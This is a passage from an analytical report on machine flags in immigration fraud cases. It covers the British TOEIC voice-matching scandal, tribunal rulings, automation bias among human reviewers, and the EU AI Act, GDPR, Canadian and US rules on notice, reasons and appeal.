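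Regularly retraining a secret model on new cases is a common alternative to designing one that resists gaming. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this approach could perform poorly and adapt slowly, and the model sometimes never stabilized because applicants kept responding to the latest version. The delay would be worse for an immigration agency, since the new cases would show only the fraud that officers had already found. When testers find an easy way to beat a check, the agency should immediately rely less on that evidence rather than wait for enough real cases to retrain the model.

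## From a machine's flag to a finding of fraud

An audit or a flag gives an agency a reason to look closely at a file, but a finding of fraud requires proof that something in the file is false and that the applicant knew it. In 2014 the British government skipped much of the work of proving this for tens of thousands of people whom software had linked to cheating in English tests. Organised cheating did take place, and twelve years later courts are still deciding who took part.

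### The English tests of 2014

TOEIC was one of the English tests that Britain approved for immigration applications. The American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran it through local test centres. In the speaking part, the candidate talked into a headset at a computer, and the centre uploaded the recording for marking elsewhere.

On 10 February 2014 the BBC's Panorama broadcast undercover film from two of these centres, showing entire rooms of candidates stepping aside so that stand-ins with better English could take the exam. One centre sold a "guaranteed pass" for £500, about three times the official fee, and paid the stand-ins £50 an exam. By April 2019 courts had convicted 25 people of organising or assisting the fraud.

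After the broadcast, ETS checked its recordings at the Home Office's request. Software searched the recordings for the same voice under different names, and two people listened to each match. ETS marked a test "invalid" only if the software and both listeners agreed. It marked a test "questionable" if the evidence was weaker, and sometimes only because many other results from the same centre were invalid. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in 2019 that ETS had classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and 39% as questionable. The combined figure of 97% therefore overstates how many recordings contained a suspicious voice.

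The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results and did not get an expert opinion before it began cancelling the visas of people with invalid tests. People with questionable results could take another test. Officials visited ETS for one day in June 2014, without a voice expert, according to the APPG on TOEIC (2019), a cross-party group of members of parliament supported by the charity Migrant Voice. The group also learned that the department held a confidential meeting of experts that August. Peter French, a forensic speech expert who attended, told the group that the experts had listed technical questions for ETS to answer before anyone could assess the evidence. He never received the answers. The department eventually cancelled or refused permission to stay in more than 40,000 cases, according to the High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026).

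### What a voice match could show

ETS compared the recordings with each other and never with the voices of the people it accused. A voice that recurs under several names is good evidence that a stand-in took the tests, but a candidate's name could end up on such a recording in other ways.

| What happened | Does the voice recur under other names? | Is it the candidate's voice? | What could settle the matter |
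|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate used a stand-in | Yes | No | Payments, messages, the centre's own lists |
| The software and listeners confused two similar voices | Only apparently | Yes | Comparison with the candidate's own voice |
| The centre replaced an honest candidate's test | Yes | No | Audits of the centre, its seized computers |
| Someone attached the recording to the wrong person | Yes | No | Test numbers, log-in records, the original file |

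Experts have mostly argued about the second row. An expert for the National Union of Students said in 2015 that the software could have been wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. French, whom the Home Office commissioned in 2016, put the rate of false accusations at under 1%. These figures are closer than they look, because the software and two listeners all had to agree. If they made mistakes independently at the 2015 rates, all three would be wrong in 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.8%, of cases. Their mistakes probably were not independent, since two voices similar enough to confuse the software may also confuse a listener.

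The experts had revised their estimates by the time the Upper Tribunal considered the question. The students' expert, Philip Harrison, then estimated from an ETS pilot exercise that about 1% of the invalid results were wrong, and French allowed for perhaps 3% because he lacked some information. If 1% were wrong, about 340 tests would be affected, and at 3% about 1,000. French also told the parliamentary group that his figure held only if the results ETS had supplied were correct, and that it could not show whether any particular person had cheated.

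The auditors found patterns that the cheating shown on television did not easily explain. Thousands of people with invalid speaking tests had low scores in the multiple-choice test, so nobody seems to have given them the answers. This is weak evidence of innocence, because a client could have paid for help with the speaking test alone. The 100 invalid speaking tests with scores below the level required for study are harder to explain, since a client would have little reason to hire a stand-in who speaks poor English. The Home Office had not investigated either group. The National Audit Office nevertheless concluded that cheating had probably taken place on a large scale, because of the unusual spread of marks and the many invalid results at centres whose staff had been convicted.

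### What happened to the accused

By the end of March 2019 about 11,000 people who had taken the test had left Britain, some 7,200 of them voluntarily and about 2,500 by forced removal. Of 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won. The Home Office had not recorded why, and some won on human rights grounds without disproving the accusation, so 3,600 is not a count of false accusations. The Home Office had also let 4,157 people with invalid tests stay, 477 of whom had become British citizens.

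Many of the accused could not examine the evidence against them. A former students' union officer estimated that, of the roughly 300 students on the union's lists, perhaps five obtained their recording in the first eight to ten months. Three students who gave evidence to the APPG on TOEIC had found basic errors in the Home Office's data. Its spreadsheet listed two of them as having taken the test in Leicester, which neither had ever visited, and listed one of these two, a Pakistani, as Bangladeshi.

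The damage also reached people whose results ETS had marked only as questionable, and people who had never taken the test. The group heard that the lists sent to universities did not separate invalid results from questionable ones, and that most universities withdrew every student named. When the government closed colleges that it associated with cheating, it offered help to 4,795 of their students, and 837 used it.

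### How tribunals came to accept the evidence

An appellant in a British immigration case generally has to prove their case, but the Home Office has to prove an allegation of dishonesty. The standard is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not, however serious the accusation.

In April 2016 the Upper Tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the department's evidence and decided that it was only just enough to give the accused a case to answer. The two appellants gave plausible accounts and won. Five months later, with more evidence before it, the tribunal ruled against a man who accepted that the voice on his recording was someone else's. Experts in that case listed gaps in ETS's record-keeping, but the tribunal found his account demonstrably false.

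The Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022) went much further and called the evidence "amply sufficient" to prove cheating unless the accused person can answer it. The tribunal reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Film, convictions and records seized from the centres showed fraud on a huge scale. An accusation that would normally be surprising was therefore quite plausible.
2. The voice matches agreed with what witnesses had seen, and there was no proper basis for an error rate above 3%.
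3. The system generated a unique number when each candidate logged in. Centres that sold passes had every reason to credit each one to the client who had paid, and ETS's worldwide business depended on attaching results to the right people.
4. Experts had shown where the records might have gone wrong but had not found an instance in which they did.
5. A candidate would notice a stand-in taking over the seat, or a cursor moving by itself.

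Good English is a weak defence, because someone who could pass the test may still cheat out of nerves, lack of time or contempt for the system.

The critics' best answer to the fifth point was the "hidden room" method. Candidates sit a normal-looking test in one room while stand-ins take the same test in another, and the centre uploads only the stand-ins' answers. An honest candidate might never know that their answers had been replaced. The Upper Tribunal's *Varkey & Joseph* (2024) examined internal ETS documents about this method. An October 2013 assessment described how a centre could run two rooms without leaving a trace on the testing platform, and in January 2014 an ETS security specialist named a college where staff were "sure this has happened".

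The tribunal accepted that some centres had hidden rooms but decided that most had used simpler methods, which need the candidate's cooperation. The documents were vague about the technology. A man who had reported the hidden room at that college also wrote that its staff did not let anyone take their own test, so an honest candidate would have found out. The tribunal held that a possible explanation is not necessarily probable.

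It also rejected a comparison with the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to false accusations against people who ran post office branches. There was no evidence of similar faults in ETS's software, and the fraud here came from people who manipulated the tests. This answers the argument about bugs, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about hidden rooms, because a dishonest centre could make an honest person look guilty even if the software worked correctly.

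### What an accused person has to produce

After these rulings, even a consistent denial is very unlikely to succeed. The Court of Appeal held in 2023 that a believable account was not enough if it did not cast serious doubt on the test evidence. An accused person needs details of the day that match the records, and preferably documents from the time, such as emails, receipts or proof of travel.

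Mr Varkey's case shows how the tribunal tests an account. He was a nurse with a degree in English literature, and he had already reached the required speaking level in another test, though he had failed its reading part. He said he had failed the TOEIC speaking test on Monday 21 May 2012 and passed it on 19 June, but ETS ran no speaking and writing tests on Mondays. He remembered 12 to 15 people at the June session, but the records showed ten, and the recordings of nine of them matched voices in other candidates' tests. He accepted that the voice on his own recording was not his. The tribunal found that he had cheated.

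Some of these discrepancies are stronger evidence than others. Few people can reliably say whether ten or twelve strangers were in a room over a decade earlier, and the Home Office first acted against Mr Varkey in September 2017, five years after the test. The tribunal acknowledged the limits of memory but treated missing documents as a point that can count against the accused, although someone who paid in cash and threw away the receipt in 2012 could not have known it would matter.

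A High Court ruling in June 2026 improved the position of people who have already won at a tribunal. Three men whom the Home Office had accused of cheating were claiming damages. Two of them had won before the First-tier Tribunal, and the department had not appealed, but it wanted to defend itself by alleging again that they had cheated. The judge refused to allow this because a party generally cannot reopen an issue that a tribunal has already decided between the same people, according to Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office*, a summary by the claimants' barristers. The third man lost on this point because no tribunal had cleared him. The department had granted him permission to stay the day before his hearing.

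The High Court also held that it could not treat the Upper Tribunal's findings about other people as evidence against these claimants. In a later ruling on the same claims, the judge allowed the Home Office to rely on the underlying evidence, such as concessions by experts, but not on the tribunal's conclusions as established fact, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court strips fraud insinuations from Home Office defences*. The court did not find the voice evidence weak in either ruling. The rules on using earlier rulings can also work against the accused. In another case before the Upper Tribunal, the Home Office argued that a 2017 ruling prevented a man from disputing again that he had cheated.

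People who win at a tribunal do not always get back what they lost. Under the Home Office's instructions to caseworkers, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), a person in Britain whom a tribunal clears of cheating normally gets six months' permission to stay, and then has to apply under another route or leave. The Home Office refused one man permanent residence although a tribunal had found the accusation against him unproved. The department took the case to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled it for July 2026, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The King on the Application of Md Shahadat Hossain* (2026).

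### The dispute over the rulings

The tribunal's reasoning depends heavily on how common cheating was, and the base-rate formula supports this. Suppose that ETS's process caught 80% of tests by stand-ins and wrongly marked 3% of honest ones. Then 98% of the invalid results would be correct at a centre where stand-ins took 70% of the tests, but only 58% at a centre where they took 5%. The rulings are therefore most convincing for places like the London College of Social Studies, where Mr Varkey took his test. ETS found stand-ins in 97 of 100 sessions there and did not clear any of the 1,281 speaking tests.

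These figures are not independent of the accusation, however, because they come from the same voice analysis. Film, confessions and seized lists are better evidence about a centre. The tribunal recognised in 2024 that cases lie on a spectrum, and that some evidence about a centre does little to show what probably happened there. The Home Office can easily overlook this distinction. According to the Upper Tribunal's decision in one appeal, a Home Office representative accepted that the department's written grounds had misdescribed the 2022 ruling on recordings that do not match the appellant.

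Critics also object to the weight that judges give to a mismatched voice. In at least eight of the ten court cases in which French compared voices, the recording was not of the student, so the software had not confused two similar voices. But the recording would also be of a stranger if the test centre had replaced an honest student's test, or if ETS had attached the student's name to the wrong file. The case against a student whose voice does not match therefore depends on how rare these events were, which nobody has measured.

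Deciding thousands of cases on the same general evidence creates a further difficulty. If that evidence makes guilt 97% likely for each of 1,000 people who have kept no documents, a tribunal that applies the law correctly will rule against all of them, including about 30 who are innocent. Raising the standard of proof would not help those 30 unless it required near certainty. They need evidence about their own tests, which someone would have had to collect in 2014, when centres still had their computers and candidates still had their emails.

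### When the supplier makes the mistake

An honest supplier can make applicants look like cheats, just as ETS's dishonest test centres did. In June 2026 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, fined the testing service IELTS £875,000 after an automated system marked nearly 100,000 tests incorrectly, according to Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026).

A candidate whose test was marked wrongly had a genuine certificate with the wrong score on it. If the supplier later corrected its database, an officer comparing the two would see a higher mark on the certificate than in the official record, as with a forgery. British rules have allowed officials to refuse an application over false information even if the applicant did not know about it. But the Court of Appeal decided in 2010 that "false" here means dishonestly false, so an innocent candidate should be safe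 if the officer considers that the mark may have been an error.

The pattern of mismatches can help distinguish forgery from a marking fault. Forgers change scores on particular certificates, usually to just above a pass mark. A marking fault affects many unconnected people who took the same version of a test, and it may lower scores as well as raise them. An agency that suddenly finds hundreds of mismatches from one supplier should ask the supplier about its system before it writes to any applicant.

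### How well people check the machine

Leaving the decision to a person protects applicants only if that person can spot the machine's mistakes, and research on face matching gives reason to doubt that people can.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. They did no better than students, and officers with longer service were no more accurate. Some officers were very accurate, which suggests that agencies should test staff before choosing them for this work.

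Software can make the reviewer's job harder. A system that searches a passport database returns the faces most similar to the applicant's, so the reviewer sees only difficult comparisons. White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on such a system in a 2015 study and found that they made errors on more than half of the searches for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did about as well as students, while specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

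In *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger asked participants to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatched pairs when these made up 10% of the total than when they made up half, even if they could correct an answer or look again. Impostors are probably much rarer than one in ten at most visa counters.

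A machine's result also changes how people judge what they see. In 2020, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, and told some of them that a computer or another person had already decided whether the faces matched. These volunteers told matching from non-matching pairs just as well, but their ratings moved towards the decision they had been given, whether they thought it came from a computer or a human. Experts can also be swayed by what they are told. In a small 2006 experiment, Dror and colleagues showed five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had earlier judged to match, but described them as a well-known false match. Four of the five no longer called them a match.

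Combining human and software judgments works well when each is made separately. Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that combining one forensic face examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings. An officer who has already seen the algorithm's answer cannot improve accuracy as much.

The ETS listeners were in the weaker position because they heard only pairs that the software had already matched. At one stage they confirmed more than 80% of 33,000 matches. ETS could have learned more about the listeners' accuracy by mixing in pairs of recordings known to come from different people and counting how often they called those a match.

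### Steps between the flag and the finding

These failures suggest an order of work for any flag that could lead to a finding of fraud:

1. **Name the item.** The flag should identify what looks false and why, for example that the voice on a recording of 19 June also appears under four other names. An officer cannot investigate a score of 0.93, and an applicant cannot answer it.
2. **Look for a mistake in the records.** Staff check the name, date, nationality and place against the applicant's own documents, and ask the supplier about known faults. This would have exposed the students listed in the wrong city.
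3. **Test the suspicion with a second method.** The method should fail for different reasons from the one that raised the flag. Running another voice program over the same recordings would have repeated many of the same errors.
4. **Let the applicant answer.** The applicant sees the item, or hears the recording, while memories and documents are still fresh.
5. **Give the decision to an officer who has not seen the score.** The officer gets the item, the result of the second test and the applicant's answer, and decides separately whether the item is false and whether the applicant knew.

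The second method, comparison with each person's own voice, also makes mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 invalid results include 20 honest people whose voices the software confused with others, 10 honest people whose tests a centre replaced, and 970 cheats. A comparison that is right 95% of the time would clear 19 of the 20 and almost none of the 10, and it would wrongly clear about 49 cheats. An officer should therefore weigh it with evidence of a different kind. For example, one centre's spreadsheet had a second name in brackets, probably the stand-in's, beside 145 of 795 tests. A candidate with a second name beside their entry would have much more to explain than one without.

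Hiding the machine's score from officers does not help much if the machine flagged every file they review. The agency can mix in files from its random audits and fictitious files that contain known fakes. Officers then cannot assume that a file is suspect, but they see enough fakes to keep looking for them. The agency also learns how often each officer misses a fake or accuses an honest applicant. An officer who cannot establish dishonesty should be able to record that and return the file to the normal queue without a mark against the applicant.

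When a single tool flags thousands of people, the agency should test a sample before it acts against anyone. In spring 2014 the Home Office could have picked 300 invalid results at random, interviewed the candidates and compared their voices with the recordings. If ETS had been wrong about 20% of them, roughly 60 recordings would have contained the candidate's own voice. If none had, the department could have been 95% confident that such errors affected fewer than about 1% of the invalid results. The voice comparison would not have shown how many centres had replaced honest candidates' tests, but the department could have asked the same 300 people what they remembered while their answers were still easy to check.

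All this takes time, and some cheats would have kept their visas for several more months. The Home Office could have limited this harm by starting with the centres where the evidence of fraud was strongest, and by letting people keep their existing status, but not gain a better one, until an officer had decided their case.

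## Notice, reasons and appeal

An applicant can clear up a mistake only if the agency reveals what it suspects and someone has the power to change the decision. Contestability, the practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, answer them and have the decision changed, depends heavily on where a person applies. An EU country that refuses a visitor visa must give reasons and allow an appeal. An American consulate can refuse a visa by citing only a section of immigration law, and courts rarely review the refusal.

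### What an applicant needs to contest a decision

| Need | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Notice that the agency used a machine | British asylum seekers cannot correct an AI summary of their interview, because nobody tells them it exists |
| The item that counted against them | An applicant who hears only that their papers are unreliable does not know which letter to replace |
| The evidence | Most students accused in the English-test cases could not listen to the disputed recording for months |
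| Time and help to answer | A foreign university may take two months to confirm a diploma, but a USCIS notice of intent to deny allows at most 30 days |
| A reviewer able to overturn the result | The agency can repeat a refusal that a court has already annulled |
| Protection from removal meanwhile | The applicant may win after losing a job, a home or a safe place to live |

Missing any one of the six is enough to stop an honest applicant from overturning a wrong refusal. If each were in place for 80% of wrongly refused people, and the gaps were independent, only about 26% would have all six. An agency therefore can't treat a small number of successful appeals as evidence that it makes few mistakes. It could measure directly how often applicants can get errors corrected by planting a known error, such as a namesake's conviction, in fictitious files and counting how many testers get it corrected.

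Applicants learn almost nothing from a standard line on every form warning that the agency may use AI. A notice that software matched their name with a particular list entry is far more useful, because they can dispute the match with a birth date or a father's name.

### Which immigration tools the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. The entry on migration covers four kinds of tool: lie detectors and similar tools; tools that assess the risk a person poses; tools that help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including whether evidence is reliable; and tools that detect, recognise or identify people. The exception for verifying travel documents applies only to the last kind.

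Under the European Commission's guidance on the Act, *Migration, asylum and border control management*, software that checks a passport's inks, signatures or chip does not count as identifying people. But the same software is high-risk when an authority uses it as a step in deciding whether someone qualifies for a visa, a residence permit or asylum, so the exception does not keep a visa office's forgery detector from being high-risk. The table gives more examples from the guidance.

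| Tool | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Voice analysis that suggests whether a visa applicant is truthful | High-risk |
| Score that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying | High-risk |
| Search of old files for patterns of document fraud | Outside the list, until someone applies the patterns to named applicants |
| Software that highlights word-for-word differences between two statements | Exempt, unless it judges whether the differences matter |
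| Neutral summary of an interview | Exempt, unless it adds facts or assesses credibility |

The exemption for summaries leaves a gap, because a summary can omit an important fact even if it adds nothing and makes no judgments. Britain is outside the EU, but an EU country that copied Britain's summary tool could argue that the tool is exempt.

Citizenship is a larger gap. The part on examining applications covers asylum, visas and residence permits, so a forgery detector used only on citizenship files seems to fall outside it. A security score for the same applicants may still be covered, because the part on risk applies to anyone who has entered the country. A score built entirely from rules that officials wrote may not be an AI system under the Act, even if it leads to investigations of thousands of people. Critics also object that the uses on the list remain legal. The legal blog Verfassungsblog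 pointed out that the Act classes these four migration uses as high-risk instead of banning any of them.

### What the Act requires, and when

For an applicant, five duties matter most:

- Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and override it. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match, but a country can waive this for migration if its law treats the rule as disproportionate.
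- Agencies must give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must tell applicants that they are using the system. These duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*.
- Agencies must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- Developers and agencies must register the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Article 49* puts migration systems in a section closed to the public, and leaves out the description of the data they use and how they work.
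- A person whom a decision harms can ask the agency to explain the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. But the European Commission's *Article 86* lets EU or national law make exceptions.

The duty to tell applicants is the most valuable of these safeguards, because people who know about the system can ask about it. Secret registration is the weakest, since lawyers and researchers cannot use it to find out which tools a country has. A public register could name each tool without disclosing its thresholds.

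Applicants will have to wait for most of this. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as migration. Under the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a public authority has until 2 August 2030 to make a system comply if it is already in use when the duties begin, unless the authority significantly changes its design. The deadline is the end of 2030 for AI in the EU's large migration and border databases that was in service before August 2027. An agency could therefore install a fraud detector in November 2027 and, if it leaves the design alone, run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the new requirements.

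The right to an explanation formally took effect on 2 August 2026 because the EU did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant's attempt to use it before then will probably fail.

### Data protection law on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people a general right not to face a decision with legal or similarly serious effects that is based solely on automated processing. A country can authorise such decisions by law if it adds safeguards. Most immigration agencies would reply that an officer makes the decision, so whether the right applies depends on how much the officer actually decides.

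The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the banks give it "a determining role" (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The ruling relied on a German court's finding that lenders drew strongly on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

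An immigration agency could face the same argument if its officers nearly always follow a flag. Agreement alone does not prove that the flag decides the case, because a good tool and a good officer will often agree. Suppose officers refuse 90% of flagged applicants. If they refuse 85% of similar files with the flag hidden, the flag changes little. If they refuse only 30%, the flag is responsible for about two-thirds of the refusals, and the agency would struggle to argue that its officers decide.

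When a decision is automated, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. An Austrian customer did so after a phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) held that the company had to explain which of her data it used, and how, clearly enough for her to challenge the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

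Telling immigration applicants what raised their risk score is risky because it can also help forgers. Suppose a score rises because the applicant's employer is missing from the company register. Given that reason, an honest applicant can explain that the firm trades under another name, but a forger can name a registered company next time. An agency can reduce the harm by confirming the job with the named employer, whether or not it is registered, so that the forger's next application also fails.

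Under the ruling, a company that considers the information protected must also give it to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Helbing, a German data protection lawyer, reads this as favouring openness in principle without creating a general duty to disclose algorithms. A country may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. An immigration agency whose supplier refuses to explain a detector should expect the same rules to apply if the agency's decisions count as automated.

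### What EU courts require when the evidence is secret

An applicant may also need reasons from a government that did not decide the case. Before issuing a visa for Europe's passport-free Schengen area, a country sometimes has to consult others, and any of them can object. Migration Law Clinic's *CJEU Judgment Visa Consultation and the Right to an Effective Remedy* (2020) describes how the Dutch authorities refused an Egyptian and a Syrian applicant after such objections. The authorities gave them a standard ground about public policy, security or health, but not the reasons behind it.

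The CJEU ruled that a refusal must state the objecting country, the specific ground and, where appropriate, the essence of the reasons. According to *CJEU* (2020), a summary by the European Council on Refugees and Exiles (ECRE), the Dutch courts could check whether the authorities followed the procedure, but only the objecting country's courts could examine whether its objection was justified. Frasca criticised this for complicating the right to a remedy. An applicant in Cairo might have to sue in Hungary to challenge a Dutch refusal. The same problem arises when a flag comes from another agency's watchlist, since the office that refuses the visa often can't explain or correct the entry.

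The CJEU's furthest-reaching ruling on machine-generated suspicion concerns airline passengers, whose records EU countries screen automatically to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Because the screening had produced many false matches, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) required staff to review each match individually. It also banned self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the court's reasoning that opaque AI may make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match, and so deprive the person of an effective remedy.

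If the person goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the screening criteria and how the program applied them. The person must be able to do the same, except where state security is at stake. The ruling concerns police use of passenger records, so it does not bind visa offices directly. But it suggests that a secret fraud pattern which an agency may keep from applicants during the application could become evidence if a refusal based on it is challenged in court.

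In 2022 the same court ruled on the case of a refugee in Hungary. Hungary had withdrawn his status because two security agencies considered him a danger, but they gave no reasons. The court held that he had to be told at least the substance of the information against him and be able to use it in his defence. It also held that the asylum authority could not simply adopt the agencies' unexplained opinion. An unexplained risk score raises much the same problem.

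### Canada's directive and its courts

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy in force since 2019, requires more than the EU currently does. Departments must assess a system's impact before using it, give notice, explain decisions, monitor results and tell people how to challenge them. A person must make the final decision at impact levels 3 and 4, but the visa and spousal models are at level 2. The directive binds departments but does not in itself give applicants a right to sue, so its effect on an individual case depends on the courts.

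The court cases have mostly concerned Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows officers an application's details in a more convenient format. The immigration department maintains that Chinook does not use AI or recommend decisions, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. Applicants have argued that the tool encourages officers to refuse people without reading their evidence.

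| Case | What the applicant argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haghshenas, 2023 | Using Chinook made the refusal of an Iranian entrepreneur's work permit unfair | The court upheld the refusal, because an officer had made the decision |
| Mehrara, 2024 | Using Chinook was unfair and limited the officer's discretion | The court found the refusals unreasonable for other reasons |
| Espinosa Cotacachi, 2024 | Using Chinook was unfair | Speculation about AI was not enough |
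| Bista, 2026 | The officer's reasons for refusing a study permit were inadequate | The court sent the case back, because government lawyers could not supply better reasons later |

Fasken's *Federal court affirms the assistance of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* and Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* describe the Haghshenas, Espinosa Cotacachi and Bista cases. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, reports that the judge in Mehrara admitted a 1,105-page affidavit, and it expects the ruling to help future challenges. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* was less hopeful, summing up how much applicants are entitled to know about the technology as "not much at all".

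Whatever software was involved, the courts ask whether the officer's reasons make sense given the evidence. The Federal Court of Canada has explained that ignoring evidence makes a decision unreasonable, which is separate from whether the procedure was fair. Applicants for temporary visas and work permits also start from a low standard of procedural fairness, according to another 2026 case reported in Yazdani's *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (2026). Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, sees a coherent framework emerging in which AI may assist officials but not replace them.

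Court review of only the officer's reasons works well when a machine's mistake shows up in them, for example when an officer overlooks a bank letter that is in the file. It works badly when the reasons look sensible and the mistake came earlier. In Canada, for example, the deciding officer doesn't see the output of the fraud-pattern tool, so the flag doesn't appear in the officer's reasons. The court may therefore never learn why staff checked one applicant's letter and not another's.

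### American visa refusals

Under the doctrine of consular nonreviewability, American courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's decision on a visa. The main exception applies when a refusal affects a US citizen's constitutional rights, and even then the government usually only has to give a reason that is legitimate on its face.

In 2024 the Supreme Court narrowed that exception in *Department of State v. Muñoz*. The consulate in El Salvador had refused Sandra Muñoz's husband an immigrant visa under a provision about people likely to commit crimes in the United States, without explaining what he was supposed to have done. After the couple sued, the government disclosed that the officer believed he belonged to a gang, partly because of his tattoos. The court held that a citizen has no constitutional right to have a foreign spouse admitted, so Muñoz could not use such a right to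 demand a fuller explanation.

When an officer finds that someone lied to get a visa, the law requires written notice of the legal provision but does not require the officer to identify the lie. The finding can bar the person from the United States for life unless they obtain a waiver. An officer can also refuse a visitor for not proving that they will go home, without mentioning a suspected forgery. That spares the applicant a fraud finding but leaves them nothing specific to answer. They can apply again, and a supervisor may review the refusal, but there is no outside check on an AI error that both the officer and the supervisor accept.

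People who deal with USCIS inside the country have better protection. Before the agency refuses them, a federal regulation generally requires it to tell them about unfavourable information they do not know of and let them rebut it, with an exception for classified material. But the Supreme Court ruled in December 2024, in *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, that courts cannot review the agency's decision to revoke an approved family petition after concluding that an earlier marriage was a sham. The petitioner can file again and seek review if the agency refuses the new petition, but this lengthens a process that may already have taken years.

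### Giving reasons without teaching forgers

Precise reasons help honest applicants most, but they can also help forgers. Agencies and courts have tried four ways to deal with this. They are easiest to compare on a single case, a bank statement that software flags because it shares a hidden template with 30 others.

| Method | What the applicant learns | What a forger learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
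| Disclose the item but not the detection method | The bank has no record of the account on page 2 | That the office asks banks | Needs evidence apart from the secret pattern |
| Give a summary | The office doubts the financial documents | Very little | May be too vague to answer |
| Use a security-cleared advocate | Often little more than the summary | Nothing, if the advocate keeps the secret | Expensive, and the advocate can't freely question the client |
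| Drop the evidence | Nothing, because it no longer counts | Nothing | Some forgeries succeed |

The agency should normally disclose the item that raised its suspicion, as in the earlier example of the employer who denied writing a letter. If a bank misspelt the applicant's name, the applicant can then send the correct spelling. Disclosure also improves the agency's work, because the agency has to turn its suspicion into a fact that an outsider can check.

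A summary is acceptable only if it is specific enough for an honest person to respond with evidence. In a 2013 case about a man whom Britain had barred on security grounds, the CJEU held that the state must tell him at least the essence of those grounds, even if it may withhold the evidence behind them. In a file of 40 documents, "We doubt your documents" is too vague to answer, but "We doubt that the statement dated 3 March came from your bank" is probably specific enough.

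In 1997 Britain created security-cleared lawyers called special advocates for immigration cases involving national security, and Canada adopted a similar system in 2008. The advocate challenges the secret material in a closed hearing, but after seeing it generally cannot discuss the case with the applicant without permission. An advocate could expose a bad error rate or a biased training set, but might never learn that the applicant and a brother use the same accountant, which would explain why their documents share a template. The European Court of Human Rights recognised this limit in 2009, when it required that people in detention know enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. The system is also too costly for ordinary fraud cases, which can number in the tens of thousands.

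An agency can drop secret evidence and lose fewer cases than it might expect. Suppose a secret pattern flags 500 bank statements a year as forged, and banks confirm that 450 are false. The agency can refuse those 450 applications by disclosing the banks' replies. Only the other 50 cases depend on the pattern, and if the agency reveals it to win them, it could miss most such forgeries the next year. In those 50 cases, it can disregard the statement and ask for other proof of income, such as a tax record. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so the agency can still refuse someone who has no good evidence, without calling them dishonest. The officer who assesses the new evidence should not know about the pattern, so that the agency does not punish applicants for an unproven suspicion.

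### A reviewer who can change the result

An appeal can correct a machine's error only if the reviewer examines the facts. A second officer who reads only the same flag repeats the first check. The reviewer should see the original document, the issuer's reply and the applicant's answer, and should be able to order a new test.

The reviewer also needs the power to change the decision. Hungary took this power away from its courts in asylum cases, so they could only annul a refusal and send the case back. The asylum office refused Alekszij Torubarov, a Russian businessman, again after a court had twice annulled its earlier refusals. The CJEU ruled in 2019 that when an authority ignores a judgment like this, the court must be able to replace the decision with its own. An agency could also repeat a refusal unintentionally, by sending an annulled case back to an officer whose screen still shows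 the old flag. It should remove or correct the flag before anyone looks at the case again.

People who have already left the country find it much harder to answer an accusation of dishonesty, because they may be unable to give live evidence or find a lawyer. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that deporting two men before hearing their human rights appeals was unfair for similar reasons. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that a return order against a refused asylum seeker must not take effect while their first court appeal is pending. American law gives less protection at the last stage, when a person challenges a removal order in a federal appeals court. They have to ask for a stay, and the government can remove them if the court refuses one.

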